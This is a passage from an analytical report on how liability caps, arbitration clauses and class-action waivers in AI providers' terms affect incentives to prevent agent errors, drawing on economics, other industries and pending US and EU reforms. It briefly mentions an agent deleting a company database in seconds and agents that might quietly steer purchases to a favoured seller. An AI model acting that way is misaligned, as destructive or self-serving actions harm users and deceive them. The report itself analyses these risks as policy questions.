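A user in Munich can recover more than a user in California after the same agent mistake, but liability is also meant to deter mistakes. Terms that reduce what a provider has to pay should weaken that deterrent. How much they weaken it depends on what else pushes providers to be careful, and most of the evidence comes from aircraft, hospitals and stockbrokers rather than AI.

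### What a provider saves by preventing errors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, helped build the standard theory of deterrence. In the theory's simplest form, a company takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. A company that has to pay for all the harm its product causes will therefore take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if the company cares only about profit.

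Suppose a provider has one million subscribers, each with a 0.2% chance a year of losing $600 to an agent's error. That makes 2,000 errors a year, which cost users $1.2 million. A better confirmation step would cost the provider $400,000 a year and halve the errors. If the provider had to cover every loss, the step would save it $600,000 a year, so it would pay for itself.

Now suppose the terms cap each user's recovery at $240, a year's fees, and only 2% of victims claim. The $400,000 precaution would still prevent 1,000 errors, but only 20 claims, which would save the provider $4,800. Leaving the agent as it is would be much cheaper for the provider, but users would go on losing $600,000 a year that the precaution could have prevented.

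The table varies the claim rate and adds arbitration fees. It uses the earlier estimate that a single case would cost OpenAI $5,530 in fees, or about $111 per user when cases are batched in groups of 50.

| What the provider pays per claim | Victims who claim | Yearly saving from the step | Does it cover the $400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $600 | 100% | $600,000 | Yes |
| The full $600 | 2% | $12,000 | No |
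| $240 cap | 100% | $240,000 | No |
| $240 cap | 2% | $4,800 | No |
| $240 cap plus separate fees | 2% | $115,400 | No |
| $240 cap plus separate fees | 7% | $403,900 | Yes |
| $240 cap plus batched fees | 100% | $350,600 | No |

Either the cap or the low claim rate alone is enough to make the step unprofitable. With no cap, the provider would break even only if two-thirds of victims claimed. A law that abolished caps but left claims at 2% would raise the saving from $4,800 to $12,000, still far less than the step costs.

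Arbitration fees matter more than damages in this example. If 7% of victims each filed separately, the fees would make the safety step worthwhile for the provider even with the cap. But the provider has cheaper options. It can leave the agent as it is and refund $600 during the 60-day talks to anyone who seems likely to file, which costs $24,000 a year at a 2% claim rate. Or it can batch the claims, in which case the step doesn't pay for itself even if every victim files. The fee is also the same for weak and strong claims, so it is a crude way to reward care.

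The 2% is an assumption, and the real rate for agent errors is unknown. Consumer finance claims were rare when the CFPB first counted them. Media Matters' *Forced Arbitration Is Terrible For Consumers And Right-Wing Media Love It* (2013), which is openly partisan, quotes a Reuters account of 1,241 cases, when tens of millions of people were under arbitration clauses. Nobody knows how many of those people had a complaint, so these figures don't give a claim rate.

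Newman and Sawicki imagine a user bound only by the kinds of terms that more than half of the 86 AI products they studied use. That user loses access to court and any negligence claim, and could probably recover no more than $100. They conclude that users will not bring some good claims. This seems right, but they inferred it from the wording of the contracts and did not measure claims or safety.

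### Customers, prices and reputation

Shavell is also a prominent sceptic of how much liability achieves in practice. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that customers and regulators already push makers of widely sold products to be careful, so lawsuits may add little safety at a high cost.

Part of their argument is that well-informed customers will pay for safety. In their example, a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of losses, and the manufacturer will include it without any threat of a lawsuit because buyers will gladly pay the extra $25. The same logic applies to the confirmation step, which would cost 40 cents per subscriber a year and save each of them 60 cents on average.

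Customers also buy less from companies whose products hurt people. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an *E. coli* outbreak in 1996, and Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration.

Cancellations could easily matter more to an AI provider than capped claims. If one in ten of the 1,000 victims protected by the confirmation step would otherwise have cancelled for a year, the provider would keep $24,000 in fees, five times the $4,800 it saves on claims. That is still far less than the step's $400,000 cost. Retained fees alone would cover the cost only if the step prevented 1,667 year-long cancellations, which is more than the number of people it protects. They could still cover it if news of the errors would have led other customers to cancel, or if each cancellation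 would have lost the provider several years of fees.

News of this kind of error may not spread. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure weakens when losses are small, rare, hard to trace, slow to appear or concealed. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, a typical subscriber would experience one error every 500 years on average, and so could not tell from experience whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.1%. Volvo can charge more for safe cars partly because crash tests make the difference visible. The equivalent for agents would be an independently measured rate of unwanted purchases.

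Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong company, as when Audi was blamed for sudden acceleration that a US study later attributed to drivers. And reputation doesn't deter a provider that quietly steers purchases to a favoured seller, because the customer never notices a loss.

Customers learn about dangers partly through lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell concede that a suit can alert the press and regulators to a danger, which increases market pressure. A clause that moves disputes into private arbitration therefore weakens the incentives from both reputation and liability. Reputation cannot fully replace lawsuits, because it partly depends on them.

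Sceptics have a stronger case about legal costs. According to Polinsky and Shavell, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. The ratio can be much worse for small losses. Arbitrating 1,000 claims of $600 separately would cost the provider $5.53 million in fees, about nine times what the users had lost. These costs are a reason to prefer cheaper procedures, such as class actions or automatic refunds, but not necessarily to let the provider keep the money.

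Companies often defend these clauses as a way of keeping prices down. In the example, the effect would be tiny. If the provider paid for the confirmation step, compensated every remaining victim and spent as much again on legal expenses, the total would be $1.60 a year per subscriber, on a $240 subscription. The CFPB likewise did not find lower prices where companies used arbitration clauses. Consumer Federation of America (2017), a campaign group that supported the agency's rule, describes this result more cautiously as no statistically significant evidence of lower prices.

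If users would gain from better terms, competition might be expected to supply them. Economists have two explanations for why it may not:

- Choi and Spier (2010), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability*, describe a competitive market in which some customers are more accident-prone than others and companies can't tell them apart. A company that promises less compensation and charges a lower price attracts the safer customers. Its rivals have to follow, and then all of them have less reason to make the product safe.
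- Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, model a single company whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. If the accident-prone customers also gain the most from the product even after their losses, the company disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. If they gain the least, it accepts liability voluntarily and spends the right amount.

AI agents look more like Hua and Spier's bad case. People who give an agent access to their email, calendar and credit card suffer more errors than people who use it once a month, but they probably also value it more, so the provider will keep them even without a guarantee. The provider has to win over light users, to whom a guarantee is worth almost nothing. Nobody has tested whether agent users divide in this way.

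Liability can also discourage useful products. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts may treat a new kind of risk more harshly than a familiar one, even when the new product is safer overall. An agent that misses one bill in a thousand might be more reliable than the person it replaces, but a jury would see only the missed bill. By contrast, Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* describes one-sided terms as liability shields that can reduce competition and innovation. Neither page includes measurements of these effects for AI.

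### Users, business customers, insurers and outsiders

Users who bear the loss have a reason to be careful, and some precautions, such as setting a spending limit, are quick for them to take. The best evidence for this effect comes from small aircraft. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 US law that freed manufacturers from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Manufacturers could no longer change those planes, so any effect had to come from owners and pilots. Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%.

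That is a large effect among people who already had every reason to avoid crashing. But it should not reassure anyone about AI agents, because the study was designed to cover a case where the aircraft manufacturers had no precautions left to take, whereas an AI provider still controls its agent and can change it at any time.

Supervision also has limits. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Users' incentive to supervise depends on knowing that they will bear the loss. In a study that Newman and Sawicki cite, only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. Someone who wrongly expects a refund for an agent's mistakes has no more incentive to watch it than someone who would get one.

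Business customers are better placed than consumers to press suppliers for safer agents, though small businesses can rarely negotiate. A bank can test an agent before buying it and insist that the supplier share the cost of failures. If the supplier responds by improving the agent itself, consumers benefit too, because they use much of the same software. They don't benefit if it instead adds a control panel that only corporate administrators can use, or a refund clause in a confidential contract.

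An insurer that covers a provider's liability can charge more for a careless product or require safeguards before it issues a policy. But it has reason to do so only for losses it may have to pay. In the example, the terms reduce the provider's liability from $1.2 million to $9,600 a year, which leaves an insurer little reason to pay an engineer to inspect the agent. Insurance therefore mostly passes on the incentive that liability creates.

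Insurers can also decline the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business cover. An exclusion leaves the provider or its business customer to pay for its own errors, which might make it more careful. But it also removes the one outside party that has both money at stake and the data to compare companies' records.

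Regulators can make up for missing lawsuits if they learn of a problem. Aviation has an unusually strong system for this, since the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident. No US agency does that for AI agents. In consumer finance, when government cases and class actions overlapped, the class action was filed first 62% to 71% of the time, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Dodd-Frank Study Scrutinizes Arbitration Agreements*. The CFPB found only a limited number of these overlaps, and an earlier filing date doesn't prove that the lawyers tipped off the agency, but it suggests that an agency working alone would sometimes have started later.

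People who never accepted the terms can still sue for their full loss, and Polinsky and Shavell consider the argument for liability strongest for these outsiders. A fisherman harmed by an oil spill can't punish the oil company by buying less of its oil. If the same safeguard protects users and outsiders, the threat of outsiders' lawsuits may be enough to make the provider build it. For example, requiring an agent to ask before it emails anyone new protects the recipients as well as the user. But outsiders' lawsuits give the provider no reason to add a confirmation step for purchases, which protects only the user. The threat is also weaker where outsiders can't discover that an agent caused the harm, or where they lose only money.

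### What happened to safety when liability changed

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the main statistical studies of American product liability. Product liability expanded greatly in the 1970s and 1980s, so if lawsuits made products safer, accidents should have fallen faster during that period.

The studies found no such effect. George Priest, a law professor, found none in national accident rates, although his figures included many accidents that no product had caused. Manufacturers of small aircraft paid $24 million to defend and settle claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. John Graham analysed motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no measurable benefit. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

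Graham also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements, because reputation and regulators would eventually have produced them. In some cases, liability might have been sufficient by itself or led to the change sooner.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability made flying small aircraft more dangerous. The industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new planes fell by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes or bought home-built ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

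Something similar could happen with AI if liability made commercial agents so expensive that people instead installed free ones with no company behind them, such as OpenClaw. An extra $1.60 a year wouldn't make people switch, but large awards for injuries might raise prices enough to do so, particularly for a small provider.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call this evidence "surprisingly scant". They object that Polinsky and Shavell treat a lack of proof that liability works as a reason to abolish it, a test that few bodies of law would pass. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much and leave out the principle that someone wrongfully injured should be able to hold the manufacturer responsible. They accept that product liability law is expensive and sometimes unpredictable.

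There are two further reasons not to rely heavily on these results for AI agents. First, aircraft, cars and vaccines are among the most heavily regulated products, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that liability may matter more elsewhere. Second, most of the studies measured what happened when courts added liability to an industry that people could already sue for negligence. A $240 cap instead removes 60% of the existing liability for a $600 loss, and a larger share for a larger loss.

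Research on damages caps in medicine is therefore a closer comparison. Between 2003 and 2005, five US states limited compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) compared the change in preventable harm to hospital patients in these states with the change in states that had not passed such laws, which removes trends that affected every state. Patient safety generally fell after the caps, according to the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

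This is the best evidence that caps on damages make people less careful, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. The caps covered only pain and suffering, so patients could still recover their medical costs in full. A provider's cap is stricter, so its effect could be larger. Doctors also have liability insurance, which reduces the threat of a lawsuit, and hospitals differ from software companies in many ways.

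Other research on medicine and driving offers less evidence that liability improves safety. *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*, a review article, reports that many studies found no significant link between a higher risk of malpractice liability and better care. Jotwell's reviewer counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability makes drivers more careful, and calls the results mixed.

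### What arbitration did to conduct

Brokerage is the best field for studying arbitration itself, because almost every US brokerage contract requires it and the industry's regulator, FINRA, publishes the awards. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines about 5,000 disputes between investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. FINRA gives both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes names from it.

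Arbitrators whose past awards favoured the industry were 50% more likely to get the case than those who favoured consumers. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each side's strikes would cancel out, but firms keep their own rankings and learn from each dispute, while most investors arbitrate once. The gap narrowed when investors hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on a median claim of $240,000. Egan and colleagues modeled the system and estimated that awards would be $60,000 higher on average if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator. About 60% of that difference comes from firms' skill at striking unfavorable arbitrators from the list of candidates. The other 40% arises because arbitrators earn money only when chosen,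 so all of them have a reason to favor the firms, which remember past awards.

NAM, the arbitration organisation OpenAI uses, also lets each side strike arbitrators from a list, so a provider with many cases could gain the same advantage. This would hardly matter for an ordinary agent error, because the estimated gap of eight percentage points comes to $48 on a $600 claim, much less than the claimant would lose to the cap. It would matter more if a business claimed for a wiped database or an injured user claimed for medical costs.

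Egan and colleagues also suggest that lenient arbitration encourages advisers to cheat their clients. About one adviser in ten has a record of misconduct, and misconduct is concentrated in areas with older and less educated households. But they offer the effect on advisers' behavior only as an implication of their results, because nearly all firms use arbitration and there is no comparison group to show how advisers would behave without it.

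Investors, at least, believe that class-action waivers save companies money. James Fallows Tierney, a law professor, studied share prices around 11 events between 2012 and 2017 that raised or lowered the chances of the CFPB's planned ban on such waivers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New Study Suggests Investors Place Significant Value on Arbitration Clauses* (2026), the shares of 47 affected companies generally moved as expected compared with a control group, and rose most clearly when the Senate voted to repeal the ban. This account comes from a law firm that pioneered the waivers and welcomes the result.

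This is good evidence that companies expect to pay less when customers can't sue together, which is half of the deterrence argument. The evidence doesn't show how companies would have responded to the ban. They might have treated customers better to avoid lawsuits, or simply paid more lawyers and settled weak claims.

*Limiting Consumer Choice, Expanding Costly Litigation* (2017), a critique of the ban, points out that the CFPB had found no evidence that firms without arbitration clauses treated their customers better or complied more with the law. This is a fair criticism of the agency's case, which assumed that the clauses affect how firms behave. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that the clauses are harmless, because firms that choose arbitration differ from other firms in size, products and legal risk, and a simple comparison can't separate these differences from the effect of the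 clauses.

Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. *The Economics of Class Action Waivers* concludes that a company's reasons for blocking class actions match society's interests in many settings and conflict with them in many others, and that waivers can make products less safe under some conditions. Agent errors seem to fit those conditions fairly well, since the losses are small and spread across many users, who can't judge the risk beforehand.

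### What AI companies have done

AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits, but mostly after lawsuits over death or serious injury. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of being sued in August 2025 over Adam Raine's death. Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers in the same week that two Texas families sued it in December 2024, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

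Both companies had liability caps in their terms when they made these changes, so the clauses didn't remove all pressure. But courts are least likely to enforce a cap in such cases, which are also the ones newspapers are most likely to cover. The effect of the lawsuits also can't be separated from that of the press coverage, the Senate hearing and the regulators' questions that accompanied them.

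OpenAI, Replit and Railway promised safeguards after well-publicised mistakes by agents, without a lawsuit. This supports Polinsky and Shavell's view that reputation can work quickly. But these cases don't show how a provider treats an error that 2,000 unconnected people each report to customer support.

Differences between contracts might eventually make it possible to test whether the clauses weaken the incentive. Anthropic lets US consumers go to court and join class actions, and OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI caps its liability to consumers in the United States but not in Europe. Someone with both companies' error records could check whether the provider facing more liability fixed its agent sooner. Comparing OpenAI's American and European users would be difficult, since a confirmation step added for Europeans probably protects Americans too. For the same reason, European law may already be making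 American users safer, though the effect is likely to be small while few Europeans bring claims.

### When the loss is a catastrophe

The example above concerns frequent small errors. For a rare disaster, the liability cap in the terms usually matters less than how much money the company has.

Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage to outsiders, for instance by disabling hospitals or power networks. The average harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it owns, so its average liability is $500,000 a year, and the safeguard would save it only $250,000.

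The outsiders in this case never agreed to any terms, and no court would limit their claims to $100. The incentive still fails because bankruptcy limits how much the company can lose. Damage to its reputation adds no further deterrent if the claims would already put it out of business. Insurance might increase what the company can pay, but insurers are wary of a risk that could produce thousands of claims on the same day from the same faulty model.

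When a disaster hits users, a liability cap can determine whether the provider has reason to fear it. If a bad update let an agent drain $5,000 from each of a million subscribers, they would lose $5 billion, but a cap of $240 per subscriber would limit the provider's liability to $240 million, which a large company could survive. But a court could set the cap aside if it found gross negligence, as California law allows.

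A company's size also affects its incentive to make agents safe. A company like Google could pay for a much larger accident than a startup that has built its agent on the same model, so the startup has a weaker financial reason to guard against the same danger.

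## Public enforcement and proposed reforms

Terms of service don't bind government agencies, which never accepted them, so a regulator can go to court over losses that users can't pursue themselves. But agencies bring few cases, so most proposed reforms aim to restore users' ability to bring their own claims.

### Why the clauses don't bind a regulator

Eric Baker agreed to arbitrate any employment dispute when he applied for a job at the restaurant chain Waffle House. Sixteen days after he started as a grill operator in 1994, he had a seizure at work, and the company soon fired him. He never began an arbitration. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, and the agency sued Waffle House in its own name, seeking back pay and damages for Baker and a change in the company's practices.

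The appeals court let the EEOC seek only changes to Waffle House's practices, because it considered money for Baker a private matter that he had agreed to arbitrate. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). The FAA makes private arbitration agreements enforceable, but it doesn't require anyone to arbitrate who hasn't agreed to. The EEOC was not a party to Baker's contract, and Congress had given the agency control of its own case, including which remedies to seek.

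By the same reasoning, the FTC or a state attorney general should be able to sue OpenAI regardless of its arbitration clause or batching rule. However, the Court noted that an employee who accepts a settlement may limit what the EEOC can recover, so a regulator might recover little for a user who had already taken $240 from a provider.

An agency also needs a statute that lets it collect money for victims. In 2014 the FTC sued Amazon for billing parents for in-app purchases their children had made without permission. Amazon's terms required customers to arbitrate at the time, but the FTC won in court, and more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds. An AI agent that skips its confirmation step and charges a saved card would be open to much the same complaint.

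The FTC would find those refunds harder to win today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision behind most of the agency's refund cases authorises injunctions but not monetary relief. The FTC can still recover money from a company that breaks one of its specific rules, but no such rule covers purchases by AI agents. Without a rule violation, it must first complete its own administrative proceedings and then prove dishonest or fraudulent conduct. State attorneys general are often better placed because many state consumer laws let them seek restitution directly.

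### What regulators have done so far

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the case as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky accuses the company of exposing minors to sexual content and misleading parents about safety. According to the complaint, one child mentioned more than 50 times that she intended to commit suicide, and nobody alerted her parents.

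Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, but not compensation for the families, some of whom settled their own lawsuits in January. The state's case could still lead to the public ruling that those settlements avoided, though no court appears to have decided its claims yet.

Other agencies have mostly investigated or sent letters. The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025. California began investigating sexual images made with Grok on 14 January 2026, and nine days later 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action from Grok's maker. These actions all concern children, mental health or sexual images. Regulators with small budgets will understandably start with these harms, but that leaves users to seek remedies for wrong purchases and deleted files on their own.

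Antitrust law gives an idea of how much enforcement public agencies leave to private plaintiffs. Newman and Sawicki note that private plaintiffs file hundreds of antitrust cases in a typical year, while federal agencies bring a few dozen at most.

The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits too. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents define who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent. Terms that keep users out of court are one reason to expect few new precedents, so the administration's approach would work better if it also addressed those terms.

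### Bills that would void the clauses

Several proposals in Congress would remove some of these terms. The last row of the table shows what a state could do by itself.

| Proposal | Arbitration clauses | Class-action waivers | Liability caps | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Probably void | Void | Void if unreasonable | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FAIR Act | Void in consumer disputes | Void in consumer disputes | Unaffected | Passed the House in 2019 and 2022, never the Senate |
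| Hawley–Blumenthal data bill | Void for claims under the bill | Void for claims under the bill | Unaffected | Introduced in July 2025, not passed |
| State legislation | Federal law overrides a ban | Federal law protects them inside arbitration clauses | States can void them | Varies |

Of the proposed reforms, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would affect the most clauses. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the $3,000 holiday would count as harm. In most states, people can't recover a purely financial loss under negligence law.

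Section 201 would bar terms that waive any right, exclude a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. A class-action waiver excludes a procedure, and the clause sending Grok users to Texas excludes every other court. A $100 cap on a $3,000 loss looks unreasonable, but judges would have to decide whether a cap of, say, ten times the yearly fee is reasonable. Individuals could sue over a forbidden clause, the US attorney general could seek penalties for it, and a successful plaintiff could recover reasonable lawyers' fees, so companies could no longer leave void clauses in their contracts without financial risk.

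One weakness in the drafting is that the bill never mentions arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the federal statute at issue referred to consumers' "right to sue" and voided any waiver of their rights. The Court found that Congress had not clearly ruled out arbitration. The word "forum" in section 201 is stronger, but companies would surely litigate whether it covers arbitration. Congress could avoid that dispute by naming arbitration agreements, as it did in its 2022 law on sexual harassment.

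The other weakness is the definition of "deployer", which includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. If a developer is insolvent, section 302 lets a court hold the deployer liable in its place. The sponsors probably had companies in mind, but the wording could cover a person who asked a bankrupt startup's agent to book a hotel.

*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes the senator comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. Critics of the bill have focused on fairness to companies. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which National Law Review flags as a possible due process problem. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists five sponsors and no action beyond the referral to the Judiciary Committee.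 The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

The Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal (FAIR) Act is older and broader. In every industry, it would void arbitration clauses and class waivers that consumers and workers accept before a dispute arises, but would let people choose arbitration afterwards. Democrats, consumer groups and trial lawyers support it. The US Chamber of Commerce opposes it, as do nearly all Republicans in Congress, which is why it has stalled in the Senate.

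Under the FAIR Act, a ChatGPT user could join a class action over a missing confirmation step, but OpenAI could still invoke its liability cap, which can be as low as $100, and its exclusion of liability for lost data. The Hawley–Blumenthal data bill would also leave such limits in place. It would create a claim for misuse of personal and other covered data but void only arbitration clauses and class waivers, as Newman and Sawicki point out.

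Two newer proposals would mainly help third parties. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would hold developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and both could face criminal penalties. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on a House discussion draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties aren't bound by the terms of service, but they usually lack a legal rule that makes someone pay for their kind of loss.

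At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that state tort law and the FTC's existing powers could already hold AI companies accountable, because the common law adapts to new situations. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the common law can adapt only if cases reach judges.

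### What states can do

The FAA would override a state law against arbitration clauses in AI contracts, as it overrode Montana's requirement that contracts give notice of arbitration in underlined capitals and California's rule on class waivers. But the FAA protects only agreements to arbitrate, not a $100 liability cap, negligence waiver or indemnity in the same document.

A state could therefore void all three in consumer contracts, and the new rule would apply in arbitration as well as in court. The user with the $3,000 holiday would still have to arbitrate, but could win $3,000 instead of $240. But if an arbitrator misread the state's law and applied the cap anyway, the user would have almost no way to appeal.

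States can also set damages high enough to make a single claim worth filing. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. A user bound by an arbitration clause would have to take that claim to an arbitrator, but a $225 filing fee is worth paying to recover $1,000, though not to recover a grocery bill. Similar damages for each purchase an agent makes without a promised confirmation would give OpenAI's users a reason to file, even in batches of 50.

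Another 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't void any contract term, so a provider can still cite the clause that makes users responsible for their agents. In 2024, California lawmakers passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have voided contract terms shifting a developer's liability under the bill to its customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it over its wider approach to regulating large models.

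Many states rely on public enforcement instead of private claims. Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. This avoids any conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, but it leaves victims dependent on one office's priorities.

A compromise is to let private parties sue on the state's behalf. The group suing Walmart over missing chemical warnings avoided arbitration this way. A state could let users bring such claims against AI providers and keep a share of the penalty. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2022, in a case about California workers, that a company can still force the plaintiff's own part of such a claim into arbitration.

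### Federal override of state AI laws

Congress could take away some of the states' room to regulate AI. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Progressives in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts objected, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported.

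The two representatives introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It overrides state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and leaves state consumer protection, privacy and child safety laws in place. Rep. Lori Trahan's office credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

Senate drafts differ on how far they would override state AI laws. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. An earlier draft, the Trump America AI Act, would override some state rules but permit stronger ones. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), Barnes & Thornburg expects general state consumer law to survive that act. The AI LEAD Act would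 also let states go further than its own protections. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a freeze on state AI laws.

The effect on contract terms will depend heavily on how any override is worded. A state law that voided liability caps "in AI products" would be an obvious target, but one that voided them in all consumer contracts would probably survive most of these drafts because it would not be specific to AI. The broader law would also be harder to pass, since businesses such as gyms and phone companies would have reason to oppose it.

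### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

Europe has much less need for new rules on liability caps and arbitration, because its consumer law already voids most such clauses. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act and planned to publish its proposal in the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative screen design, addictive features, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Consumer groups support the plan, while technology companies argue that authorities should first enforce existing laws.

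The rules on manipulative design could matter most for AI agents. They might cover an approval screen built to get a quick "yes", or an agent that steers purchases to a favoured seller. The act could also deter unfair clauses if it made even the first use of one punishable. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, so users are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

### Voiding terms and penalising their use

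Newman and Sawicki reject the mildest reform, requiring companies to explain their terms better. Research they cite found that showing people unenforceable terms made them more likely to believe the terms were enforceable. A clear procedure for getting consent could also encourage more companies to use harsh clauses, because they would know how to make them enforceable.

One recommendation is to void the most one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that keep using them, especially those that combine several. The penalty might be a fine, a legal presumption that the company is liable, or both. A ban on class-action waivers alone would leave in place liability caps, negligence waivers and clauses requiring users to sue in a distant court, any of which could still make a claim worthless.

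The proposed reforms follow the law on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining competitors. California has voided these clauses since 1872, but employers there kept putting them in contracts. Some states now fine companies for each worker whose contract contains one.

A fine per user would persuade providers to delete a clause. In the earlier example, 2,000 of a provider's million subscribers lose $600 apiece each year, and 40 of them file claims. The $240 cap saves the provider $14,400 a year, while a fine of two cents per subscriber would cost it $20,000. But deleting the cap would add only that $14,400 to the provider's yearly liability, far too little to justify a $400,000 safety measure. Penalties would therefore remove such clauses without making agents much safer, unless more users also filed claims.

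The presumption of liability could do more, because it would spare users from proving what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect. It is also harder to justify. A provider whose terms contained several void clauses might have to pay for a loss its agent didn't cause if it lacked the evidence to rebut the presumption. Lawmakers would also have to decide which clauses count and how many would trigger the presumption. Newman and Sawicki leave these details open and describe their contribution as mainly empirical.

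They see state legislatures as a more likely route than Congress, and suggest that agencies could ban terms by rule. Recent attempts by agencies have gone badly:

- The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to ban terms that let financial companies rewrite contracts alone or waive consumers' legal rights. It withdrew the proposal four months later.
- The FTC banned most non-compete clauses in 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

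Under Kim's proposal, someone who had misused an agent might lose their claim, but outsiders could recover from the company without proving carelessness, regardless of what the user had agreed to. This would help the people in Grok's altered images more than someone whose agent bought the wrong hotel package.

### Duties that providers could accept

Providers could also change their terms without waiting for a law. In April 2026, the research project Loyal Agents reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that they neither promised nor expressly denied duties of loyalty or care. Paying for a subscription made no real difference. OpenAI's business terms do contain a denial, stating that the company and its customers are not agents of each other.

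Loyal Agents proposes that providers accept limited duties, such as confirming certain actions, disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping information confidential. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could make these promises to its own customers even if the model developer doesn't. A duty of loyalty would help most when an agent steers purchases to a favoured seller, because the provider would have broken a promise even if the user got the item they asked for.

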